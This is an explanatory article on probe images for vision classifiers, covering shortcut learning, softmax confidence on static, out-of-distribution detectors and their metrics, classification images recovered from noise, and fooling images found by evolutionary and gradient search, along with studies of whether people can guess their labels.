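# Static, patterns and other unusual images as tests of vision networks

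## What is a probe image, and what can it show that an ordinary test cannot?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. A probe image is a picture that a tester makes or chooses to learn how the network arrives at its answers. It need not resemble the pictures the network will classify in use. Testers have tried all-black frames, abstract patterns, static, a cat with the skin of an elephant, and photographs of things not on the network's list. The classifier returns an answer for each, and that answer can reveal a decision rule that ordinary tests do not.

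### Training and testing on one source

A classifier learns from labelled examples. An algorithm feeds the network a picture, compares the output with the correct label, adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to move the output towards that label, and repeats this many thousands of times. Much of the research uses the same few collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on each side, in ten classes such as frog, airplane and truck. The most common version of ImageNet covers 1,000 classes of photographs. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class's keywords and then had people check the results (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, *In or Out?*, 2023).

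Developers usually shuffle such a collection, train on one part and test on the rest. High accuracy on the test pictures shows that the network has done more than memorise its training pictures. It doesn't show which features the network uses, because the training and test pictures share the same peculiarities.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. No number of test pictures from the same source could show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other corners, the network's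 accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position. A convolutional network, the usual type for images at the time, could not have learned this particular shortcut because of its design, so the example shows what a test can miss but gives little evidence about which shortcuts real classifiers take.

Geirhos and colleagues report that classifiers which recognise cows on grass can fail on cows at a beach. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could make a fair guess about a patient from the hospital's overall rate of pneumonia. Accuracy on scans from the original hospitals could not have revealed this. Researchers can reveal it with an image on which the two rules, looking for signs of pneumonia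 and identifying the hospital, give different answers. Many probe images are attempts to separate rival rules in this way.

### Why a classifier always names something

For every class on its list, the network computes a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The last step, called softmax, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

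Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture a score of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives about 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for horse. The classifier's answer is "cat", and its confidence, meaning the largest class probability, is about 67%.

The three percentages add up to 100% for any picture, including static. They depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 also give 67%, 24% and 9%, so if low scores on every class were a sign that the picture fits none of them, softmax would remove that sign. The exponential function also grows fast, so raising the cat score from 2 to 4 while leaving the others unchanged increases the confidence from 67% to about 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified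 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give this growth as a reason why softmax so often produces high confidence. Complete indecision requires equal scores for all classes, which give 10% each with ten classes and 0.1% each with a thousand, and this is rare in practice.

A classifier normally has no class for "none of these". *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the premise behind this design the closed-set assumption, which is that every image the classifier is given in use comes from the same distribution as its training data. An image breaks this assumption if it is of a kind that the training data did not contain, and researchers call such an image out-of-distribution. Usually this means that the image shows none of the classifier's classes, although the term also covers a familiar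 class in an unfamiliar form, such as a cartoon of a cat.

A network can give a confident answer to an out-of-distribution picture without malfunctioning in the usual sense. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Training rewarded the network for finding features that separate cats from dogs, but not features that separate both from airplanes. If the airplane has a feature that counts towards "dog", the network confidently labels it "dog".

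Researchers can add the missing "something else" class, but a handful of examples cannot represent everything that belongs in it. Li and colleagues added one to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice.

### What counts as a failure when no label is right

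A network makes an error on an ordinary photograph when it gives the wrong label, but static has no right label. Geirhos and colleagues object to static as a test because they think a good test needs a well-defined intended solution, and white noise "lacks a solution". The objection is sound if the goal is to measure accuracy, so testers who use such images measure something else.

One option is to count high confidence as the failure. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, discuss "rubbish class" inputs, degenerate pictures that a person would put in none of the classes. They want the classifier to give every class nearly equal probability on such a picture, and they count it as an error if any class gets more than 50%. This supplies an intended solution, though the 50% threshold is a convention. A ten-class network that gives static a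 45% probability of being a frog passes, even though an even spread would give each class 10%.

If a system can refuse pictures, it fails when it accepts a meaningless one, even with modest confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe two ImageNet networks with a cut-off at 38% confidence, the level that lets through 95% of genuine ImageNet pictures. A meaningless picture at 40% would be accepted as familiar, but the 50% rule would not count this as a failure.

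In other experiments, the label itself suggests which cue the network used. Geirhos and colleagues mention a lush, hilly landscape with no animals that a network labelled "herd of grazing sheep", and an abstract pattern that standard networks labelled "guitar" with high certainty. The first label suggests that green hills can be enough for "sheep", and the second that some pattern common in pictures of guitars, perhaps the strings or the curve of the body, is enough for "guitar". A single picture supports only a guess about the cue, so the tester has to vary the suspected cue to confirm it.

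### The kinds of probe

Plain noise and blank frames are the simplest probe images to make. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, produced one set of 10,000 noise images by drawing each colour value of each pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For another set, they drew the values from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and clipped them to the same range. Such images clearly contain no object for a network to recognise. Solid black, white or grey frames contain even less information, and Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a covered or broken camera produces very similar images. They include such frames in a set of 17 synthetic "unit-tests" that any good system ought to pass.

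A program can also make probes by repeatedly altering a meaningless picture until the network classifies it with high confidence. These are called fooling images.

Unlike static, which contains no information about any class, a picture with rearranged cues contains conflicting information about two. In the standard example, a cat with elephant skin, people see a cat, but the standard networks that Geirhos and colleagues discuss label it "elephant", which means that texture outweighed outline. This kind of probe has a sensible right answer, so it meets their demand for an intended solution. A related method removes the object and leaves its surroundings, to test whether the surroundings are enough for the label.

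The last kind of probe image is a real photograph of something outside the network's list of classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues collected 5,879 of these in 64 categories and checked each one by eye for ImageNet objects. Networks took Galápagos fur seals for sea lions, donuts for bagels and chicken quesadillas for burritos. Such mistakes matter more in practice than how networks respond to static, because unlisted animals and food are what a deployed classifier will actually encounter. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for this kind of test, counts outside pictures as "near" if they differ from the training data only in what they show, as the fur seals do, and as "far" if their style is also obviously different, with static an extreme case.

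Unlike noise, real photographs need checking to make sure they fall outside the network's list of categories, and often nobody had checked. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of the collections that researchers commonly used as outsiders to ImageNet. They found an ImageNet object in 59.5% of the usable pictures from one collection (Places) and 57.0% from another (Species). The "striped" category of a texture collection contained zebras. A network that correctly recognizes a zebra there scores worse than a weaker network that misses it. After the team removed such pictures, measured error rates fell by more than half in some cases. Older figures from these collections therefore exaggerate how badly classifiers do.

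These probes differ from adversarial examples, although popular accounts tend to mix them up. To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and adds a change too small for people to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues altered an ImageNet photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the network's label changed even though the correct label was still the same. With a probe image, anyone can see that it is static, or an elephant-skinned cat, or a fur seal. Adversarial examples test whether a network's answer stays the same after tiny changes to a normal picture, and a network could become much better at that without getting any better at handling a blank frame.

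### Detectors and how testers grade them

Because a plain classifier cannot reject a picture, engineers often add an out-of-distribution detector. The detector gives each picture a score, and the system accepts the picture as familiar if the score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest version, which uses the classifier's confidence as the score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet.

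A detector can mistakenly reject a familiar picture or accept an outsider. With a stricter threshold, it accepts fewer outsiders but rejects more familiar pictures, so the rate of one mistake means little without the other. Testers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar test pictures, then report the share of outsiders it also accepts. This is called the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. For example, if 950 of 1,000 familiar pictures and 600 of 1,000 outsiders pass, the false-positive rate is 60%.

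That number is realistic. Li and colleagues tested several detectors based on class scores on 14 ImageNet networks, and the average false-positive rate was over 60%. Contaminated test sets cannot fully explain this, because on hand-checked photographs from Bitterwolf and colleagues, the plain confidence detector had an average false-positive rate of between 47% and 79% across 26 networks.

The other common measure, AUROC, does not use a fixed threshold. The tester moves the threshold through all its possible values, plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and takes the area under the curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. Say three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outsiders score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but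 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a network is confident about images that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a network trained on MNIST digits a set of handwritten characters that were not digits. Its average confidence on them was 86%, but the AUROC was 96% because real digits mostly got even higher confidence. Whether the network can be said to distinguish these characters from digits depends on whether someone has set a confidence threshold between the two groups.

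In this report, a false positive is always an outsider that the system accepts. Some papers reverse the terms. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats the outsider as the thing to find, so there a false positive is a familiar picture flagged as an outsider. The choice of convention affects the false-positive rate but not AUROC.

All these measures depend on which outside pictures the tester picked. ODIN, a detector introduced by Liang and colleagues, divides the class scores by a large constant before softmax and changes the picture slightly to raise the network's confidence. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops of ImageNet pictures as the outside pictures, it cut the false-positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. The team had tuned it on a sample of the same outside pictures, though they report that the choice of tuning pictures hardly mattered. *Exploiting Local Flatness for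 Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and reports an average false-positive rate of 63.8% for ODIN over six outside collections, with individual results from 24% to 77%. The test conditions differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the 4.3% rate clearly does not hold for the method in general.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that the best possible score for detecting outsiders is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a picture is among outsiders with how probable it is among familiar pictures. Computing it requires the distribution of outsiders, which nobody knows for everything a camera might record. Practical detectors therefore use a substitute, which may work for one sort of outsider and be useless for another. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an example in ViM, a detector that combines the class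 scores with the network's internal features. On one pretrained network, ViM did better than plain confidence on real photographs of objects outside its classes, with a false-positive rate of 41.5% against 47.2%. On the same network, ViM accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey frame, while plain confidence rejected them all.

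## What does a classifier answer when it is shown plain static?

Plain static is random noise that nobody has adjusted for a particular network, so a classifier's label for it depends only on the network and on how the noise is generated.

### How testers make it

Gaussian noise is noise drawn from a bell curve, and its look depends on the curve's centre and width. Liang and colleagues used a curve with a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white. About 31% of the values fall below that range and another 31% above it. Clipping sets these values to the nearest limit, so the images have much harsher contrast than uniform noise.

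Goodfellow and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, which is black in an MNIST image, and a standard deviation of 1, the distance from black to white. Half of the values are negative, or darker than black, and about a sixth are brighter than white. An ordinary image file could not store these values, but a network can process them because its input is just numbers.

Both recipes produce white noise, in which each pixel is independent of its neighbours. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, which creates soft blobs. *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions*, a study of people who see faces in noise, used 402 images of grey Gaussian noise blurred with a radius of one pixel. Six of the seven participants saw a face in the same image.

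### Confidence on static

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 of their noise images to several MNIST classifiers and counted errors by their 50% rule. A maxout neural network failed on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. They then replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, which allows a network to reject all ten. The error rate was still 68%, so softmax accounts for only part of the problem.

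Softmax regression has no hidden layers and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels. It still failed on 59.8% of the noise images, so depth doesn't explain the failures either. An RBF network, which gives a class a high probability only near a particular point in the space of images, failed on none. Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity. A weighted sum keeps growing as the pixel values move away from the training data, and so does the confidence. Later researchers proved that a common type of network has this tendency. RBF networks avoid it, but they are bad at recognising pictures with ordinary variation.

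The same team also trained a maxout network on Gaussian noise. Its error rate on this noise fell to zero, and it classified digits as accurately as before. But a single small adjustment of the noise towards a chosen class could still fool it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the average confidence of an MNIST network with three layers of 256 units. It was 91% on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniform noise, compared with 86% on real digits that the network misclassified. Confidence was usually higher on real digits than on noise, so it could separate the two with an AUROC of 90% for Gaussian noise and 99% for uniform noise. They also tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Its average confidence was 77% on Gaussian noise but only 56% on photographs of scenes, although the photographs look far more like its training data.

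Whether a confidence threshold rejects static can depend on the classes the network has learned. Liang and colleagues trained one Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and another of the same design on CIFAR-100, and set each threshold to accept 95% of the network's ordinary test pictures. The CIFAR-10 network accepted 0.3% of the Gaussian noise images, and the CIFAR-100 network accepted 99.2%. Most of the CIFAR-100 test pictures still got higher confidence than the noise (AUROC 84.3%). But the CIFAR-100 network mislabelled about 20% of its test pictures, compared with 4% for the CIFAR-10 network, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them probably has to be low enough to accept static too.

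Classifiers sometimes give static higher confidence than real pictures. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports an AUROC of 24.1% for plain confidence on Gaussian noise, in tests on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. This means a noise image gets higher confidence than a familiar picture about three times in four.

These experiments date from 2014 to 2019 and used images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. They show that a network can be accurate on its own test set and still be confident about static, but the rates vary too much between networks to assume they hold for a current one without measuring it.

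### Sorting static by answer

Networks don't spread their answers to static evenly over the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network labelled 49.7% of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, ships, trucks or horses. This suggests that static might reveal something about how a network recognises each class. Psychologists had already developed a method for getting this kind of information from people.

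In *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, Ahumada (2001) traces the idea to a hearing experiment that a graduate student began in 1965. Listeners tried to detect a faint tone in noise, and the student taped the noise to find out which of its features correlated with their answers. Ahumada applied the idea to vision in 1996, with himself as the observer. He looked at two short lines, end to end and covered in noise, and judged whether the right-hand line was level with the left-hand one or one pixel higher. The left-hand line never moved, so an ideal observer would have ignored it. After 1,600 trials, the analysis showed that brightness near both lines had affected his answers, so he had been comparing them.

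The tester stores the noise pattern and the answer from every trial. Afterwards, the tester sorts the patterns by what was shown and what the observer answered, averages each pile pixel by pixel, and subtracts:

$$c = (\bar{n}^{12} + \bar{n}^{22}) - (\bar{n}^{11} + \bar{n}^{21})$$

The first number in each pair is the stimulus and the second is the answer, so $\bar{n}^{12}$ is the average noise from trials on which the observer saw stimulus 1 and answered 2. The classification image is $c$. Brighter noise was associated with answer 2 where $c$ is positive and with answer 1 where it is negative. If the tester shows noise alone, there is only one average for each answer, and the formula becomes $c = \bar{n}^{2} - \bar{n}^{1}$.

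Take a classifier for pictures of four pixels, each either white (+1) or black (−1). It adds the first two pixels, subtracts the third and ignores the fourth. If the total is positive it answers A, and otherwise B. The tester doesn't know this rule and shows it all 16 possible pictures once. Eight get the answer A. The first pixel is white in six of these and black in two, so its average is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The same calculation for the other pixels gives:

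| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of pictures labelled A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average of pictures labelled B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A minus B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row is exactly the hidden rule.

Ahumada proves that this works for any observer who multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, provided the noise is Gaussian and white. Each noise pattern then consists of a part proportional to the weights and a remainder. Only the first part can affect the answer, so the remainder averages to zero in every pile, leaving a multiple of the weights. People also sometimes answer differently when they see the same picture twice. Ahumada models this as a threshold that varies randomly, which makes the classification image fainter but doesn't change its pattern.

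The method works even when there is never anything to detect. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* (Schyns, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments that told participants half of the noise images contained a hidden face or, in another version, the letter S. Every image was pure noise. Participants were more likely to report a face or an S when the noise resembled what they expected, even slightly, and the classification image recovered the expected shape. *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* reports that observers in such experiments firmly believed they had seen the letter, or a smile on a face. These participants could also answer that they saw only noise, an option that an ordinary classifier lacks.

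### One million noise images and a digit classifier

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to a small convolutional network that read MNIST test digits with 99.2% accuracy. They gave it one million white-noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. Because there were ten possible answers, they did not subtract one average from another. The averages for 0 to 7 were recognisable as those digits. When they gave the averages back to the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled 2.

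Most of the million images were labelled 8. Borji and Lin suggest this is because 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits, but that can't be a general explanation, because the maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues never labelled static as 8. Two other kinds of network that Borji and Lin trained on MNIST never labelled static as 1. The most common label evidently depends on the particular network and noise, not only on the shapes of the digits.

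Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages contained by using them as a crude classifier. They multiplied a real digit by each average, pixel by pixel, added up the products and picked the average with the largest total. This classified 25.8% of test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The averages therefore contain information about digits, obtained without showing the network any digits. But the network itself classified 99.2% correctly, so the averages lack most of what it had learned.

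Borji and Lin ran the same test on logistic regression, which scores each digit with a weighted sum of pixels. The method should work best on this kind of model. Its averages classified 47.6% of digits correctly, although they didn't look like digits to a person. The model's actual weights, used in the same way, scored 83.8%, so a million images did not fully recover the model. Borji and Lin take the readable averages from the convolutional network as a hint that such networks extract features in the way human vision does. Their own comparison weakens this argument, because the unreadable averages classified digits more accurately than the readable ones.

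### What an average leaves out

A classification image is a first-order description, which means it treats each pixel separately. Suppose the four-pixel classifier instead answered A whenever its first two pixels matched. White-white and black-black pairs would cancel out in the A pile, and the two kinds of mixed pair would cancel out in the B pile. The classification image would be blank, although those two pixels alone determine the answer. Researchers can look for such rules by analysing pairs of pixels, but a 28-by-28 image has 306,936 pairs, and natural features also involve larger groups.

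A single template also can't describe how a network recognises an object that may appear anywhere in the frame. MNIST digits are centred and roughly the same size, so a given pixel shows much the same part of the digit in every picture of a 3. A frog in CIFAR-10 may be on the left or the right, large or small, light or dark. Borji and Lin's averages for CIFAR-10, again from a million noise images, did not resemble the classes, and they suggest poor alignment as one possible reason. Used as a crude classifier, these averages still scored 23.7%. The average training picture of each class scored only 28.7%, so even an average of the real objects makes a poor template when the photographs are unaligned.

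The method works better for features that stay in one place, as Borji and Lin showed by tampering with training data. They put a small three-by-three-pixel x in the top-left corner of half of the zeros and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network classified clean test digits almost perfectly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the tampering, but it labelled zeros with the x as ones. Its classification images had a strong spot in that corner. They also found a planted mark in a CIFAR-10 network, whose classification images were otherwise unreadable. A mark that moved from picture to picture would probably have been much harder to find.

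### The cost in samples, and structured noise

Even for a simple linear observer, the template is very faint in each noise image. Suppose an observer with two answers, and no preference between them, spreads its weights evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, Ahumada's formulas give an average image for each answer that is only about 0.03 away from zero at each pixel. With 1,000 images per answer, the random error is also about 0.03, so the template barely shows. With 100,000, the error is about 0.003. In Borji and Lin's experiment, the averages began to look like digits after roughly 10,000 images in total. A network can process a million small images in minutes, far more than a person could judge. *Classification images* (2011), a review of the method's development, lists prior assumptions about the template as one way to reduce the number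 of quantities researchers must estimate.

White noise is particularly inefficient for natural objects because, as Schyns and colleagues point out, the features of real images are dense clusters of related pixels, which independent random pixels almost never form. One remedy is to use noise that has some structure. Borji and Lin described each MNIST training image as a sum of 960 small striped patches, called Gabor wavelets, at different positions, sizes and angles. They reduced the typical combinations of patches to 250 numbers, picked new values for those numbers at random, and turned the result back into an image. A million of these images raised the score of the crude MNIST classifier from 25.8% to 35.5%. The equivalent noise for CIFAR-10 lowered the score slightly, from 23.7% to 21.7%.

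In another experiment, they used noise from a briefly trained image generator, and about 100 images were enough to produce recognisable averages. However, these images already contained faint digits, so some of the digit in each average came from the generator rather than the classifier. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek describe the underlying problem in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, which deals with nerve cells, where the same technique is called reverse correlation. The method gives rigorously interpretable results only for Gaussian inputs. With natural images, it doesn't recover the right template even for a cell that responds to just one. Structured noise therefore reduces the number of samples needed but mixes its own structure into the result.

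Labels are also uneven for structured noise. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, labelled 484,047 of a million such images as bags and three as sandals.

Borji and Lin also tested seven networks trained on ImageNet, using a million structured noise images based on CIFAR-10 photographs. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet put every image in a single class. DenseNet-201 used only two of its 1,000 classes, and ResNet-152 used 436. Borji and Lin then averaged the noise images in each class and used the averages as templates to classify real ImageNet pictures. ResNet-152's templates classified 0.18% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and the templates from two other networks scored below guessing.

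The noise images in this test were 32 by 32 pixels, but the networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224, which have 49 times as many pixels. Borji and Lin used the small size to save computing time and say that full-size noise might give better results. The experiment can't show whether the networks' predictions were concentrated in a few classes because the images were noise or because they were so small.

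## How are meaningless images found that a network is certain about?

A network is confident about plain static only by chance, so testers who want a confident answer for a particular class can instead search for a meaningless image that produces one, called a fooling image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used three kinds of search in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and coined the term "fooling images".

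The abstract of "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" mentions a network "labeling with certainty that white noise static is a lion". The lion image was random only at the start. A search then altered it over as many as 20,000 generations, until the network was almost certain that it showed a lion, though people still saw static.

The team ran its searches against two networks. LeNet, a small convolutional network, misclassified 0.94% of MNIST test digits. AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet, misclassified 42.6% of test photographs.

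### Evolving pixels

Two of the searches were evolutionary algorithms, which make randomly altered copies of images and keep the better ones. The algorithm used, MAP-Elites, stores one champion image for each class. At each step it picks a champion at random, alters a copy, and shows the copy to the network. For each class, it then compares the network's confidence in the copy with the network's confidence in the current champion.

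Suppose the champion for "starfish" has a confidence of 12% and the champion for "baseball" has 15%. The algorithm alters a copy of the starfish image, and the altered copy gets only 3% for starfish but 20% for baseball. The copy becomes the baseball champion, and the old starfish champion stays. One run can therefore search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, and an image that scores low in one class can still become the champion in another.

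In the first search, the program stored each image as a list of pixel values, a method called direct encoding. Every value began as a random number from 0 to 255. Each alteration changed about 10% of the values at first, and this share halved every 1,000 generations. The program needed only the network's output, not its internal weights.

On MNIST, the search took fewer than 50 generations to find images that LeNet classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, even after 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%. The search had reached 99% for only 45 classes, so near-certain static like the lion was rare.

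That median is low mostly because the search stopped early. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the search on AlexNet with the original settings and got a similar median of 25.89%. When they allowed about six times as many attempts per class, the median rose to 99.91%.

### Evolving patterns

For the second search, the program evolved a formula that draws the image. The formula is called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. It takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, by combining simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A very small one might set the brightness, relative to mid-grey, to

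$$b(x, y) = e^{-x^2}\sin(10y)$$

where $x$ is 0 in the middle of the image. The first factor is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the left half mirrors the right. The second factor makes horizontal stripes. Changing the 10 to 20 doubles the number of stripes across the whole image, whereas an alteration under direct encoding changes pixels independently of each other. The formulas start simple, and evolution adds more functions over time.

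Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that this search would produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people choose which patterns to breed, had already used CPPNs to produce images of recognisable objects, and AlexNet's labels for these often matched the names people gave them. But when the search selected images by the network's confidence, most of the results were unrecognisable. LeNet's confidence again reached 99.99% within a few generations. On ImageNet, median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter of the number run in the pixel search.

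For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on test photographs it classified correctly. Any confidence threshold low enough to accept most of those photographs would also have accepted most of the patterns.

The search did worst on dogs and cats, which make up well over a hundred of the ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. AlexNet was trained on far more pictures of these animals than of most other things, so it may have learned them better. Or softmax may have made the search harder, because a pattern with spaniel features raises the scores of several spaniel breeds at once, and no breed gets a high probability unless the pattern also distinguishes it from the others. The first explanation suggests that more training data would make networks harder to fool, and the second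 suggests that adding more classes would have that effect.

### Following the gradient

The third search, gradient ascent, requires access to the network's weights. It works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the pixels:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x\, p_c(x)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image and $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the chosen class $c$. The gradient $\nabla_x\, p_c(x)$ gives the rate at which that probability changes with each pixel value, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Evolutionary searches find helpful changes by trial and error, but the gradient shows which way to change every pixel at once.

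Nguyen and colleagues began with the average ImageNet picture plus very faint noise and changed it step by step until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. The team then added constraints, such as pulling all pixels slightly towards the average after each step or blurring the image a little. These made parts of objects easier to recognise but usually lowered the network's confidence. With the first constraint alone, confidence averaged 98.6%. Researchers often use images made with such constraints to illustrate what a network has learned, but some of the images' resemblance to real objects comes from the constraints.

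### What the patterns reveal

The evolved patterns often contain some feature of their class. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" image has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image is a grid of buttons. On MNIST, images that LeNet labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search selects images only by the probability of the class, so they tend to have features that distinguish the class from others and may lack features that several classes share.

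Many of the patterns repeat the same feature. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to check whether they affected the network's confidence. Confidence fell slightly in many images. They conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's global structure, since a network that had learned the structure should be less confident about an image filled with rows of buttons. The test supports a narrower conclusion, that AlexNet can be confident without the right arrangement of features. It could still use the arrangement to some extent in ordinary photographs.

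Different features can fool the network into choosing the same class. In one run, the search found similar images for three kinds of lizard and another set of similar images for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. A separate run found different images for the same classes.

A second network often responds to these features too, which suggests that they are not just accidents of one network's training. The team tested this with pairs of networks that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. On average, the second ImageNet network gave 64.4% of the patterns the same label as the first, out of 1,000 possible labels. On MNIST, with ten labels, the figure was 46.0%. But both ImageNet networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1% of the patterns.

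Patterns also transferred between networks of different designs, though less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a newer network, to 20.7% of the patterns evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. The patterns therefore contain some cues that many networks learn from the same photographs and others that work on only one network.

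Combining networks does not prevent fooling either. Nguyen and colleagues ran the pattern search against the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires each network to be at least 70% confident. But two of the networks, AlexNet and CaffeNet, had almost the same design, so a more varied group might have resisted better.

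### Can people guess the labels?

Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but noted that many of the patterns make some sense once a person knows the label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by showing 48 of the evolved patterns to people recruited online. Each pattern came with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another pattern, and participants guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images.

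Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had labelled "bagel", people still preferred the first choice for 71% of the images. When all 48 labels were on the screen at once, 88% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. The result hardly changed when the researchers asked people what the image was rather than what a machine would call it. Even with eight images of evolved static, 81% of participants matched them to labels better than chance. Zhou and Firestone point out that this static often contains a small, faint "object" near the centre.

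Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often people agree with the network. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person guessing blindly will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. By that measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network.

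Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people had matched AlexNet's label for about 10% of the images, where chance is about 2%. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on as many as half of the images. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, including one for "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

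To find out what people were relying on, they also ran new experiments in which they replaced the random alternatives for ten of the patterns with labels that shared an obvious visual feature. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the other options were now "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers chose these labels to be confusing, so the lower figure isn't a typical rate of agreement. But the network also had these labels among its 1,000 options and was still more than 99% confident in "volcano". People could see that the image had something in common with a volcano, but they couldn't tell that the network's label was "volcano" rather than "lighter".

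Agreement also depended on how the image was made. With ten labels to choose from, people agreed with the network on 26% of the ImageNet images but were at chance on the directly encoded MNIST images. Dujmović and colleagues then made their own static by gradient ascent against AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet-18. Participants saw three of these images and picked the one they thought matched a given class. They did no better than chance, and agreement wasn't significantly above chance for any single image. Zhou and Firestone's result for evolved static therefore doesn't extend to all static that fools a network.

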